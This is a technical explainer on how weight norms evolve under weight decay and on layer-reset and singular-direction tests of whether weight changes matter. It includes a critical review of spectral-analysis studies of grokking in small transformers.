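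A plot of distance should also show the learning rate η and weight decay λ over time, so that every schedule change is visible. Running the recurrence for r² with the actual learning rate at each step predicts the norm for the whole run, including its lag behind schedule changes. If the predicted and measured norms jump together, the schedule is enough to explain the jump. When it is still unclear whether the schedule or a transition in training caused the jump, a stronger test is to restart from a checkpoint just before the schedule change and continue with the old settings.

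**Repeat the run with the norm held fixed.** The optimizer wrapper that Wen and colleagues propose, Hyperball, does this without weight decay. Let N(X) be X divided by its Frobenius norm, R the initial norm of the matrix and u the update from any optimizer. Each step is

W ← R · N(W − ηR · N(u))

The learning rate now sets the relative size of each step directly, and no schedule can change the norm. Wen and colleagues apply this to the attention and feedforward matrices, but not to embeddings or normalization gains, whose size can carry information.

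Noise still rotates the weights when their norm is fixed. With independent steps and a learning rate of 0.014, the distance from initialization follows the same curve as in the first table and again levels off at 1.41 (own calculation). Fixing the norm therefore rules out changes in length as the cause of a jump, but the measured rotation still has to be compared with the predicted rotation.

The weights in the repeat run also need to rotate at a similar rate. Kosson and colleagues tested a related method that fixes each neuron's norm and sets its average rotation to the equilibrium value. With unchanged settings, this method and AdamW both reached a loss of 3.18 on a GPT-2 model. On a small translation model, however, it scored 20.0 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, while AdamW scored 34.6. Weight decay in the AdamW run had been too weak to bring the weights to equilibrium, so the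 fixed-norm method rotated them at a different rate. After light tuning, it scored 34.7.

If the jump in angle and the improvement in features both recur when the weight norm is held fixed, changes in the norm did not cause them. If they disappear, the result is harder to interpret, because in Pracher and colleagues' account of grokking, weight decay drives feature learning, so removing it could remove a real transition.

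### Where the theory fails

Early in training, the weights are usually far from equilibrium. The 1,024-by-1,024 layer from the earlier example would take about 7,000 steps to come within 10% of its equilibrium norm (own calculation). Kosson and colleagues (2025) found that this simple model overestimates the time, probably because real gradients are correlated from step to step and momentum adds them up. The gradient's size also changes quickly at the start, and AdamW's running average of it lags behind. A mismatch in the first few thousand steps is therefore weak evidence of feature learning.

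Weights can also leave equilibrium near the end of training. In a ResNet-20 with a cosine schedule, the equilibrium norm fell faster than weight decay could shrink the weights, so they rotated more slowly than the formula predicts.

**Weights that are not scale-invariant** can have a gradient component along their own direction. Kosson and colleagues treat this component as extra weight decay, which may be positive or negative. They tested this on VGG-13, an image classifier, without normalization. In one layer the component was near zero at first and grew later, probably because larger outputs keep lowering the cross-entropy loss once the network classifies its training data correctly. The component pushed the weights outward and partly cancelled the decay, so they turned more slowly. The adjusted formula fitted the middle of training well, but it requires measuring the component during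 the run. In such layers the norm affects the output, so a change in norm may be part of what the network learned.

**Gradients with a persistent direction** break the noise assumption even if the layer is scale-invariant. Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization*, studied updates with a steady outward component. If c is the cosine between the update and the weights, the equilibrium norm becomes

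U · (c + √(c² + 2ηλ)) / (2λ)

At their peak learning rate of 0.0024 and λ = 0.1, a cosine of just 0.022 makes this norm 2.4 times as large as a cosine of zero would (own calculation).

They created such a component in a language model with 17.65 million parameters. The model divides each attention query by its own length, so the scale of the query matrix W_Q has no effect on the output. They changed only the gradients, not this forward computation. In one version, they added only the part of the change that lies along W_Q. The norm of W_Q grew to 3.5 times its normal value and its rotation per step fell by about half, but the test loss was indistinguishable from that of normal training.

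Applying the whole change, including parts that turned W_Q and altered earlier layers, raised the test loss by 0.06. The norm of W_Q was then 4.3 times that of the normal runs, and its stable rank was 4.7 instead of 9.1. The gap in loss reached its final size within 5,000 steps, but the gap in norm kept growing long afterwards. Someone looking only at the weights would have seen that W_Q was growing and concentrating into fewer directions, but not that the network had become worse.

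## Resetting layers and directions to test whether their change matters

A weight change too large for noise and weight decay to explain may still contribute nothing to the network's performance. To test whether it does, one can undo the change in the trained network and measure how much performance drops. This requires only saved checkpoints and some extra evaluations.

### Resetting one layer at a time

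Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, introduced the procedure for whole layers:

1. Save all the weights before training and after every epoch.
2. In the trained network, put one layer's weights back to their values at an earlier epoch. Epoch 0 removes the layer's whole accumulated update.
3. Leave the other layers as they are and measure the test error, without retraining.
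4. Repeat with fresh random weights, drawn from the same distribution as the initial ones.

The last step is a control. Restoring the initial values removes only the accumulated update, while fresh random values remove the initial weights too.

Zhang and colleagues call a layer **ambient** if this treatment barely affects performance and **critical** if it seriously harms performance. They set no universal threshold because the two kinds of layer differed sharply in their networks. In the journal version, also titled *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2022) replaced "ambient" with "robust".

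They trained fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using SGD with momentum for 100 epochs. They trained most of the networks without weight decay or batch normalization.

In a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on MNIST, resetting the first layer to its initial values hurt accuracy, but resetting any single later layer did little harm. Giving any layer new random values reduced accuracy to chance, so the network depended on the later layers' particular starting weights even though it could do without any one of those layers' updates.

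In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the lower layers were critical and the upper ones ambient. ResNets had critical layers throughout their depth. The table gives their test error but leaves out the first block of each stage, which changes the size of the image representation.

| Network and data | Normal training | One block reset (average) | All these blocks frozen from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
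| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.4% | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.7% | 38.5% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.7% | 32.4% | 35.8% |

Individual blocks vary around these averages, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Wider fully connected networks had more robust upper layers, and the effect was stronger on MNIST than on the harder CIFAR-10. Whether a layer is critical therefore depends on the task and the network's spare capacity.

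### Why distance does not locate learning

If distance showed where a network had learned, critical layers would have moved furthest. Zhang and colleagues compared the two and got mixed results:

- In the MNIST network, neither the root-mean-square change nor the largest change in any single weight had an obvious relation to the cost of a reset.
- In VGG-16, some weights in the upper layers changed a lot, yet those layers were ambient. By root-mean-square change, however, the ambient layers had moved less.
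- In ResNet-50, critical layers had moved slightly further. With weight decay and batch normalization, the relation was unclear.

*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) applied the same resets to reinforcement-learning agents. It summarizes the earlier result as showing that later layers tended to move far by both measures and were still robust. The VGG-16 measurements above support this only for the largest single change.

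*The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks* (Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2019) found that distance from initialization in the spectral norm also did not separate critical from non-critical layers in a ResNet-18.

Curvature helps explain this. Near the end of training, the gradient is small, so undoing a small change d raises the loss by about ½dᵀHd, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Undoing a movement of length 1 in a direction with curvature 100 raises the loss by 50, while undoing a movement of length 10 in a direction with curvature 0.01 raises it by only 0.5 (own calculation). Distance doesn't take H into account, so the layer with the largest jump in distance need not be the one that improved the network.

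### Moving a layer part of the way back

A full reset is a crude test because it gives only one number per layer. Chatterji and colleagues instead move a module (a single convolutional or linear layer) along the straight line between its initial and final weights:

W(α) = (1 − α)W_0 + αW_T

Here W_T is the final matrix, so α = 1 leaves the module unchanged and α = 0 resets it. They also add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each weight. The **module criticality** is the smallest value of

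α²·‖W_T − W_0‖² / σ²

for which the average training error stays below a chosen threshold, with α and σ both between 0 and 1. A module has low criticality if one can move it most of the way back and it still withstands a lot of noise.

Suppose two modules have each moved a distance of 10, so distance alone cannot distinguish them. The first still works at α = 0.1 with noise of 0.1, which gives a criticality of 100. The second needs α = 0.8 and withstands noise of only 0.05, which gives 25,600 (own calculation, taking these as the best settings).

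Chatterji and colleagues also compared the singular values of a critical and a non-critical module at different epochs, and the two spectra looked similar. This is a reason not to infer a layer's importance from its spectrum. However, they examined the full weights, which can hide a low-rank change, so the spectrum of the accumulated update could still be more informative.

The criticality of all modules in a network can be added up to predict the gap between its training and test error. Across nine architectures, the rank correlation between this total and the gap was 0.55 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the squared distance from initialization, it was 0.38 and 0.33. But total criticality ranked four ResNet-18s of different widths in exactly the wrong order on CIFAR-10, as did every other measure tested. Criticality is better suited to comparing layers within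 one network than to predicting which network generalizes best.

The straight line may also cross weights that training never visited. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) therefore also moved modules back through their saved checkpoints. They scaled the noise to each module's weight norm, and found both paths informative. When they fine-tuned an ImageNet model on chest X-rays, the final layer became critical, unlike in networks trained on the X-rays from scratch.

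### Separating memorization from general learning

A layer's change may be necessary only because it stores individual training examples. To separate this memorization from learning that generalizes, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, gave 10% of the training images wrong labels, which a network can fit only by memorizing them. They then reset layers of a ResNet-9, a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, and measured accuracy on clean and mislabeled training examples separately.

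Resetting the final layers had little effect on the mislabeled examples, contrary to a common belief that networks memorize in their last layers. Mostly the same layers mattered for mislabeled and clean examples, and their position varied with the architecture. So even if a layer is critical, we can't infer from its position whether it serves memorization or general learning.

In a second experiment, Maini and colleagues tested for redundancy by resetting one layer of a ResNet-9, freezing the rest and retraining the reset layer on clean examples only. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabeled images their wrong labels, although the reset layer was retrained without those images. The other layers must already have held that information. A failure to recover the wrong labels would not show that the other layers lacked it, because retraining might have found a different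 solution.

In every layer, the mislabeled tenth of the data also contributed about as much to the gradient norm as the clean nine tenths. The gradients from the two groups pointed in nearly opposite directions for much of the time the network was memorizing. Memorization can therefore contribute heavily to a layer's gradient even when resetting that layer leaves the memorized answers intact.

### Transformers and language models

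In *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components*, Wang and Tu (2020) applied partial resets to translation models with six encoder and six decoder layers. For each attention or feedforward component, they found the smallest α that kept the drop in BLEU, the translation score, under 0.5 points. They also measured the effect of replacing each component's output with zeros.

The two tests mostly agreed. The decoder's feedforward components mattered most and its self-attention components least. The exception was the decoder's lowest feedforward layers, which were essential to the model but worked once a small part of their change was restored. A full reset would have overstated how much of that change was necessary.

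The number of unimportant components fell with more training data and rose with more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). Wang and Tu also reset the unimportant components and trained the whole model for another 20,000 steps. It scored 27.70 on English–German translation, compared with 27.53 after the same extra training without a reset, so the discarded changes were dispensable.

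Other experiments on language models remove a whole layer. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) did this for each of the 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M. Removing layer 11 raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by more than 63,000%, while removing layer 17 lowered it by 0.6%. Removing the first layer made no difference, whereas *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that only the first layer was crucial in the transformers it tested. Researchers therefore have to identify the important layers separately for each model. Removing a layer also discards its initial weights, so these experiments don't test whether the model needs the layer's update.

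For a fine-tuned model, the pretrained weights take the place of W_0, so resetting a layer means replacing it with the same layer from the original model. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) included such swaps in a study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the same study, attention weights changed most in the top layers, but training only the middle layers of OLMo2-7B gave 37.5% accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with about 28% for training all layers. Both runs used LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to frozen weights. This comparison shows where new training helps most, not whether a finished model needs its existing changes, but again the layers that changed most were not the most useful ones.

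### Resetting singular directions

The same test works for part of a layer's change. Let D be the accumulated update and D_k the sum of its k leading pieces σuvᵀ. Two versions of the layer answer different questions:

| Version | Weights | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top k | W_t − D_k | A large drop means the network needs these directions |
| Keep only the top k | W_0 + D_k | A small drop means these directions are enough |

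Both versions are worth running for several values of k, because a direction can be necessary without being sufficient. If weight decay has been strong, it is better to decompose W_t − xW_0 and build the second version on xW_0, where x is the fraction of the initial weights that remains after decay.

How to interpret these tests depends largely on the control. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) studied training runs in which attention collapses at low numerical precision. Removing each update's component along three leading singular directions of the query and key weights suppressed the collapse. With three random directions instead, all four runs collapsed. But a random direction carries almost none of the update, as the paper points out. In a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix, three random directions hold on average about 0.0003% of the update's energy, or squared norm (own calculation). The paper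 therefore added a control that removed the same amount of energy from outside the leading directions.

Equal norm is still not equal effect. In a layer of this width, a direction that lines up with the activations changes the output about 32 times as much as a random one of the same norm, so the random control would look harmless whatever the layer had learned. Three controls can separate these explanations:

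| Control | What it matches |
|---|---|
| Remove weaker directions of D until their energy equals that of D_k | Amount of movement undone |
| Subtract a random matrix with the same singular values as D_k | Rank and size of the disturbance |
| Subtract D_k with its output directions u replaced by random ones | Effect on the size of the layer's output |

If the last control does as much damage as removing D_k, the network is sensitive to any disturbance along those input directions, and the result is weak evidence about what the layer learned. Each random control needs many draws to show how much its effect varies.

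The closest published test is Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained a small network on robot manipulation, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and GPT-2 on text, each on four tasks in sequence and with five random seeds. After each task, they found the singular directions of the current weights that lay outside the Marchenko-Pastur bulk. If P_U and P_V project onto the output and input directions of this set, the part of the task's weight change ΔW that involves them is

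ΔW − (I − P_U)ΔW(I − P_V)

Subtracting the part of the accumulated weight update along the outlying directions damaged the newly learned task more than subtracting the part along the same number of random bulk directions. This held for every task in every network, and on the first task the difference was at least tenfold. When Kallel and colleagues scaled the two removals to equal energy, removing the outlying directions still did more damage in 11 of 12 cases.

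Undoing a later task's change in these directions also lowered the loss on earlier tasks in 16 of 18 comparisons. The same change can therefore be necessary on one dataset and harmful on another, so the result depends on the test data. These directions come from the spectrum of the weights, which can differ from the spectrum of the update. The same controls apply to experiments that remove the leading direction from grokked transformers or rebuild a fine-tuned model from a rank-one update.

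### Dating when a change becomes necessary

Resetting a layer to its weights from successive checkpoints shows when the layer learned what the final network depends on. If resetting it to step 2,000 severely hurts performance but resetting it to step 2,500 works as well as keeping the final weights, the network's performance doesn't depend on the layer's changes after step 2,500.

Resetting layers to a later checkpoint does not always do less damage than resetting them to an earlier one. In some of Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-50s with batch normalization, resetting many layers to their state after the first epoch did more damage than resetting them to their initial values. In the CIFAR-10 network that also used weight decay, the weights were further from initialization after one epoch than at the end of training.

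This method can also place a change earlier in training than the ability it supports. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on mislabeled examples stayed below 20% until epoch 30. Yet resetting a single layer of the final network to its weights from an earlier epoch did not erase the memorized answers.

To test a jump between steps s and t, one should therefore use the networks from those two steps:

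- **Put the layer from step s into the network from step t.** If the improvement disappears, the later network needs the layer's movement during the jump.
- **Put the layer from step t into the network from step s.** If the improvement appears, that movement was enough on its own.

To test a single direction, one can take a pair of singular vectors u and v from the final accumulated update, W_T − W_0, and measure c(t) = uᵀ(W_t − W_0)v at each checkpoint. Subtracting c(t)·uvᵀ from W_t shows whether the direction affects performance at step t. The size of c(t) and the effect of removing the direction may grow at different times. For example, if c(t) grows from step 1,000 but removal lowers held-out accuracy only from step 3,000, the early growth did not yet help on new data. If removal lowers accuracy only on training examples, memorization is the more likely explanation.

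### When a reset gives the wrong answer

**Layers adapt to one another**, so resetting a layer can hurt performance even if the layer's change encodes nothing about the task. For example, training can rotate an attention head's query and key matrices together without changing the head's behavior, and resetting only one of them then leaves them mismatched. Resetting both tests for this. In other layers, one can fit a rotation that brings the reset layer's pre-activation outputs as close as possible to the trained ones. If performance recovers, the layer had mainly changed its coordinates.

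**The restored weights may have the wrong scale.** In Xu's faster grokking runs, weight decay shrank the initial weights' contribution to 5% of its original size after 3,000 steps, so a full reset would make it 20 times larger (own calculation). One can instead restore the decayed initial weights, xW_0, or rescale the reset layer until its outputs have their trained root-mean-square size. If most of the damage disappears, the full reset caused it mainly by changing the scale.

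**Resetting a layer makes stored normalization statistics out of date.** At test time, batch normalization uses averages stored from the trained network. If the stored variance is 9 and the reset layer's outputs have a variance of 1, normalization shrinks them to a third of the intended size (own calculation). Recomputing the statistics for all later layers on training inputs, with every weight fixed, corrects this before performance is measured.

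**Redundancy can hide a necessary change.** Suppose two blocks each add 3 to the correct class's score, and the only other class scores 2 (own example).

| Blocks reset | Scores | Prediction | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 and 2 | Correct | 0.02 |
| Either one | 3 and 2 | Correct | 0.31 |
| Both | 0 and 2 | Wrong | 2.13 |

Resetting either change alone leaves the accuracy unchanged, although the network needs at least one of the two. The problem appears earlier in the loss, so one should report loss along with accuracy. Real networks behave similarly: Zhang and colleagues could not reset all the individually ambient layers of a fully connected network together without hurting performance, but they could reset about half by choosing alternate layers. Wang and Tu could remove three or four unimportant components together before translation suffered. One can check for this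 by resetting layers jointly, starting with those whose individual resets hurt performance least, until performance drops.

**Residual connections let information bypass a layer.** Zhang and colleagues found that networks still worked with fresh random weights in their ambient residual blocks, probably because the direct path dominated. *Transformer Layers as Painters* found that pretrained transformers could still handle some kinds of problems when layers were skipped or run in a different order. According to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), layers in the second half of a language model have little influence on what later layers compute and mainly refine the output probabilities. A late layer's effect is therefore easier to see in those probabilities than in later activations.

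For a residual block, one can check the reset by comparing it with deleting the block's output. If neither hurts performance much, the network barely uses the block. If only deletion does, the network uses the block's initial weights but not their update. If the reset hurts performance more than deletion does, the restored weights add a disturbance of their own, and the drop from the reset overstates how much the network needed the update.

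## Reading the leading update direction during grokking

AdamW adds its gradient step and weight-decay step separately, so one can measure how much each contributes to a leading update direction. Yongzhong Xu did this in 2026 in a series of papers on small transformers that grok. Xu also tracked the gaps between singular values, deleted the leading direction from trained networks, and switched off weight decay after grokking.

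### Three tasks and several matrices

The first task is arithmetic modulo 97. It includes six operations, such as a + b, and the networks grok four of them. In the second, Dyck-1, the network reads a balanced sequence of 24 brackets and predicts how deeply nested each position is. In the third, SCAN, it translates commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions.

| | Modular arithmetic | Dyck-1 | SCAN |
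|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 2-layer encoder | 2-layer causal decoder | 3-layer encoder, 3-layer decoder |
| Parameters | 290,000 | 150,000 | 1.5 million |
| Training examples | 4,704 | 50 | 2,048 |
| Learning rate in the spectral analyses | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Weight changes per window | 10 or 20 | 3 or 5 | 5 |

Xu trained these networks with AdamW, with a weight decay of either 1 or 0 and three random seeds per setting.

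The papers analyze two kinds of matrix. One is the step window of all the attention weights, pooled across layers. Its leading direction is a vector of 131,072 numbers for modular arithmetic and Dyck, and about 2.4 million for SCAN. The other is an individual query or key matrix W_t, without the initial weights subtracted. Neither is a layer's accumulated update, so the results don't directly show how the spectrum of W_t − W_0 behaves.

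### A gap that closes in the runs that grok

Xu's main measure is the difference between the squares of the second and third singular values of the step window. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* compares 36 runs on modular arithmetic:

| Operations | Weight decay | Runs | Runs in which the gap fell | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four that grok | 1 | 12 | 12 | 40-fold |
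| The same four | 0 | 12 | 0 | 1.2-fold |
| Two that do not grok | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1.5-fold |
| The same two | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1.1-fold |

The falls in the 12 grokking runs ranged from 15-fold to 110-fold. The gap stayed open in at least five of the six runs that had weight decay but did not grok, so weight decay alone is not enough to close it.

However, those six runs cover only two operations, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, with three seeds each. If each operation counts once, the comparison is between four operations and two, and six operations would split this way by chance one time in 15 (own calculation).

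The papers also give conflicting accounts of the exception. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* lists it as an operation that does not grok, trained with weight decay. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, describes it as a run on a² + b² without weight decay that grokked unusually late. The exception is a false alarm under the first account, but under the second it is the only run that grokked without decay, and its gap closed too, which would be good evidence that the signal follows grokking rather than decay. The averages in the table don't show which account is correct, because neither group's average is large enough to include a 15-fold fall.

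The gap is a difference between squared lengths, so it shrinks whenever the updates get shorter. If every update became 6.3 times shorter and kept its direction, the gap would fall 40-fold (own calculation), while a ratio of singular values would stay the same. Independent noise also produces a small gap. The observed fall therefore shows that the second direction stopped standing out from the third, possibly because the network settled on one direction or because a memorization signal faded into noise.

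*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* reports that the gap fell 4.5- to 50-fold in all six grokking runs on Dyck and SCAN. All six controls lacked weight decay, so this comparison can't separate the effect of weight decay from that of grokking. Xu reports that the gap also fell in the controls, but more gradually. Xu measured the fall in the grokking runs from the highest value before grokking, which somewhat inflates its size.

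### Before grokking on one task, after it on two

For individual weight matrices, the order of events depends on the task. In a typical run on modular addition, Xu found that the top two singular values were nearly equal at step 1,700. The first had become clearly larger than the second by step 2,800, and test accuracy reached 90% at step 3,100. The same order held in all 12 grokking runs.

On Dyck and SCAN, the first singular value of the query matrix was only 2–19% larger than the second when the network grokked. By the end of training it was about 1,800 to 3,200 times larger on Dyck and 6 to 12 times larger on SCAN. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* therefore calls this gap a "consequence" of grokking, driven by continued weight decay.

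The tasks may not differ this much. The top two singular values of a random matrix are normally close. In a 128-by-128 Gaussian matrix, they typically differ by about 2.5% (own calculation), and on Dyck they started at 1.39 and 1.36. In the modular runs the difference fell further, to between 0.002 and 0.02, but these are minimums over dozens of checkpoints, and the minimum of a fluctuating quantity is often small by chance.

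The date of grokking also depends on the definition. For modular arithmetic, Xu used the first step with 90% test accuracy. For Dyck and SCAN, the same paper gives two dates for each combination of task and seed:

| Task and seed | First reaches 95% | Reaches 98% in three evaluations in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 42 | 600 | 2,900 |
| Dyck, 137 | 1,400 | 4,400 |
| Dyck, 2024 | 1,000 | 7,500 |
| SCAN, 42 | 3,000 | 6,500 |
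| SCAN, 137 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| SCAN, 2024 | 2,500 | 7,200 |

Xu compared the singular values with the earlier grokking dates. Under the stricter definition, some of the growth now counted as after grokking would come before it.

Weight decay can't open this gap alone, because it multiplies the whole matrix by a constant and leaves the ratio between its singular values unchanged. The ratio grows only if the gradient maintains the first direction while decay shrinks the others. A gap that opens late can therefore reveal a feature that the network learned much earlier, as in the linear model of Park and colleagues, where the outlier emerged as the initial weights shrank.

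### How much of the leading direction is weight decay?

Xu (2026), in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, split each AdamW update into its two parts,

Δθ = (gradient part) − ηλθ

where θ is the vector of weights. Projecting both parts onto the leading direction v of the step window gives the share of the movement's energy that comes from each. The gradient's share was:

| | Before grokking | At grokking | Late in training |
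|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck | 97.6% | 5.3% | 87% |
| SCAN | 88.7% | 0.2% | 2% |

This is the most direct evidence in the series about what drives the leading direction. On both tasks, the gradient dominated at first, but weight decay dominated by the time of grokking. A strong leading direction at that point would therefore have reflected mostly weight decay rather than a new feature.

Xu describes this as a two-phase lifecycle, from learning to compression. SCAN fits this description, but on Dyck the gradient later regained most of its share. Xu explains the difference by placing the two tasks in separate classes, which depend on how much spare capacity the network has. This explanation remains a hypothesis because each class contains only one task.

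The windows are also long compared with the transition. If the Dyck checkpoints were 200 steps apart, as they mostly were in the earlier paper, a window of five changes covers 1,000 steps. Those networks first reached 95% accuracy after 600 to 1,400 steps. A window that ends at grokking can include most of the training before it, so it can't show precisely when the switch happened.

At grokking, the gradient and weight decay pushed in the same direction along v but opposed each other along weaker directions. Xu calls this alignment the signature of the transition and notes that it appeared in every run that grokked and in no control. But the controls had no weight decay for the gradient to align with, so the perfect match between alignment and grokking follows from the design of the experiment. Xu acknowledges that the match does not show that alignment causes grokking.

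For Dyck, weight decay and the gradient may agree for a simple reason. After grokking, all four heads in the first layer attended almost equally to every earlier token. This is a good way to count brackets, because averaging equally over the tokens gives the fraction that are opening brackets. Query and key matrices of zero produce exactly equal attention, so weight decay pushes these matrices straight toward the general solution. I infer that the gradient may have done the same. If so, movement driven by decay helped to build the feature, and a large decay share would not be enough to dismiss a direction as drift.

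### Removing weight decay after grokking

Xu tested whether the learned solution still needs weight decay by continuing to train a grokked Dyck network at four settings:

| Weight decay | Test accuracy | Weight norm | Linear probe R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.973 | 40.4 | 0.987 |
| 0.5 | 0.972 | 17.7 | 0.898 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.982 | 15.3 | 0.851 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 14.3 | 0.709 |

The last column shows how well a linear function of the first layer's activations predicts nesting depth, where 1 is perfect.

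Removing weight decay after the network had learned the task left accuracy at 0.97, but the weight norm ended up 2.6 times as large as with decay unchanged. A plot of distance from initialization would probably show a sharp rise after the removal, even though performance barely changed.

Xu concludes that weight decay drives compression after grokking and not generalization itself. The experiment supports only the claim about compression. It shows that the solution survives without decay once the network has found it. But no Dyck or SCAN run grokked when trained without decay from the start, so decay may still have been necessary to reach the solution.

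With stronger decay, the linear probe became less accurate, but the network did not. A small nonlinear probe reached an R² of about 0.99 at every setting, so the information about depth was still there in a different form. When a linear probe gets worse but held-out accuracy does not, it's worth trying a nonlinear probe before concluding that the network has lost a feature.

### Why deletion hurts when a small movement does not

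When Xu moved the grokked Dyck network's weights slightly along the leading direction, v, its outputs barely changed. But deleting v and the second direction from the attention weights reduced accuracy by 0.58 on average over three seeds. Deleting two random directions had no measurable effect.

Xu's explanation is that the network depends on the orientation of v but not on movement along it. A simpler explanation is possible, because deleting a direction also moves the weights along it. Let c = v · θ be the component of the weights along v. Deletion replaces θ with θ − cv, which moves the weights by c along v. The two experiments therefore test a short and a long movement along the same line, except that deletion also removes a second direction.

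The reported curvature is consistent with this. Xu measured a curvature of 0.078 along v, so a movement of length d should raise the loss by about 0.039d². That is 0.00004 for a movement of 0.03 and about 1 for a movement of 5 (own calculation). The approximation is unreliable over long distances, but it shows that the loss can barely change for small movements along a direction and still rise substantially when that direction is deleted.

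How far the deletion moves the weights depends on the angle between v and θ. The decay part of every update, −ηλθ, points along the weight vector. If decay accounts for nearly all the movement along v, v probably points nearly along θ (own inference). A short move along v would then rescale the attention weights by a small percentage, which changes little, while deleting v would remove most of those weights.

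The inference is not certain, because the gradient can cancel decay in some directions but not in others. Suppose a network has only two weights, 3 and 4. Decay pulls both toward zero, but the gradient cancels its effect on the second. The movement is then entirely along the first weight and comes entirely from decay, yet its cosine with the weight vector is only 0.6. Deleting that direction from the weights would remove 36% of their squared norm. At a cosine of 0.95, it would remove 90% (own calculations).

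Xu does not report the angle, although computing it takes a single inner product per checkpoint. Some of the other results fit the inference:

- In a SCAN network that only memorized, trained without decay, deleting the two directions cost 0.03 in accuracy, compared with 0.49 in the grokked network.
- On SCAN, v turned by only 8 degrees per window. At a learning rate of 0.0001, pure decay would leave 67–78% of the initial weights when these networks first reached 95% accuracy (own calculation). A direction that mostly consists of shrinking initial weights would turn slowly and carry little information about the task, which is what Xu found.
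- On Dyck, a drop of 0.58 leaves an accuracy of about 0.4. A network without working attention could still use the position and the current bracket, and these are enough for up to 61% accuracy if all balanced sequences are equally likely (own calculation). An accuracy of 0.4 is therefore possible even if deletion disabled attention completely.

This explanation fits the Dyck results less well, where deletion lowered accuracy by at least 0.26 in every phase of training that Xu tested. If those phases include the period when the gradient supplied 97.6% of the movement, the direction's closeness to the weight vector through weight decay can't fully explain the drop. In that case, deletion may have removed weights that the gradient had recently built.

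Xu argues that the drop is not an effect of the norm, because both deletions remove the same number of dimensions. But as with random directions in the reset tests, they remove very different amounts of norm: two random dimensions out of 131,072 contain on average 0.0015% of the squared weight norm (own calculation). A fairer control would shrink all the attention weights until they lost as much norm as they do when v is deleted. If accuracy fell just as far, the drop would be little evidence that v in particular matters. On Dyck, one could also delete v from only the query and key matrices. Uniform attention needs neither matrix, so accuracy should hardly change if the damage comes from losing the value and output matrices.

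### Do the leading directions carry the task?

*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* looked for task structure in the leading update directions. Networks that grok modular addition typically represent numbers as waves and compute with a few frequencies. The paper moved the attention weights along one direction at a time, by 0.5% of their norm, and recorded how much the network's internal activations changed for every pair of inputs. It then averaged these changes over pairs with the same answer and measured how much of the variation a single frequency explained.

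For addition, the strongest frequency accounted for 33%, 16% and 40% of the variation in the three leading directions, compared with about 2% if all frequencies were equal. The strongest frequency was nearly the same in all three. For multiplication, a similar pattern appeared once the paper reordered the numbers to match the structure of multiplication.

These links to the task are real but only partly specific to the leading directions. For addition, the next two directions reached 18% and 12%, also far above 2%. Once a network computes with a certain frequency, disturbing the network in almost any direction may bring out that frequency (own inference). For subtraction, the paper reports that the leading directions were no more concentrated than the weaker ones. For a² + b², no single set of frequencies worked well. The frequency profiles also come from a single seed after grokking, so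 they can't show that the directions carried this structure while the network was learning.

A separate intervention suggests that movement along the leading directions isn't enough for grokking. From step 500, Xu weakened the part of the gradient outside the leading directions of the trajectory PCA. Removing three quarters of it delayed grokking by 20–25%, and removing all of it prevented grokking in all 12 runs.

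When Xu kept a random subspace of the same size, weakening the rest of the gradient made almost no difference, but removing it completely stopped these networks from grokking too. Weakening it caused no delay because nearly all of the gradient lies outside a small random subspace, so the whole gradient shrinks by about the same factor, and AdamW divides that factor out (own inference). With the PCA directions, the intervention changes where the network moves. Giving more weight to the directions of greatest movement slowed generalization, so at least some of the useful learning took place in directions where the weights moved less.

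### How far other work supports these results

Xu's single-author study of grokking used three seeds per setting and networks of at most 1.5 million parameters. Xu also applied the step window to language models with 51 and 124 million parameters, but those runs had no grokking transition, and Xu did not test the split between gradient and decay at that scale. No one else appears to have replicated the split or the deletion experiment.

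*Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* comes closest to repeating the step-window result, using 15 seeds and a simpler two-layer network. It tracked the ratio of the second eigenvalue to the third, which does not depend on the size of the updates. This ratio levelled off only in the condition that grokked, and did so after grokking. But that condition used a weight decay of 0.0002 and the control used none, so the two again differ in weight decay as well as grokking.

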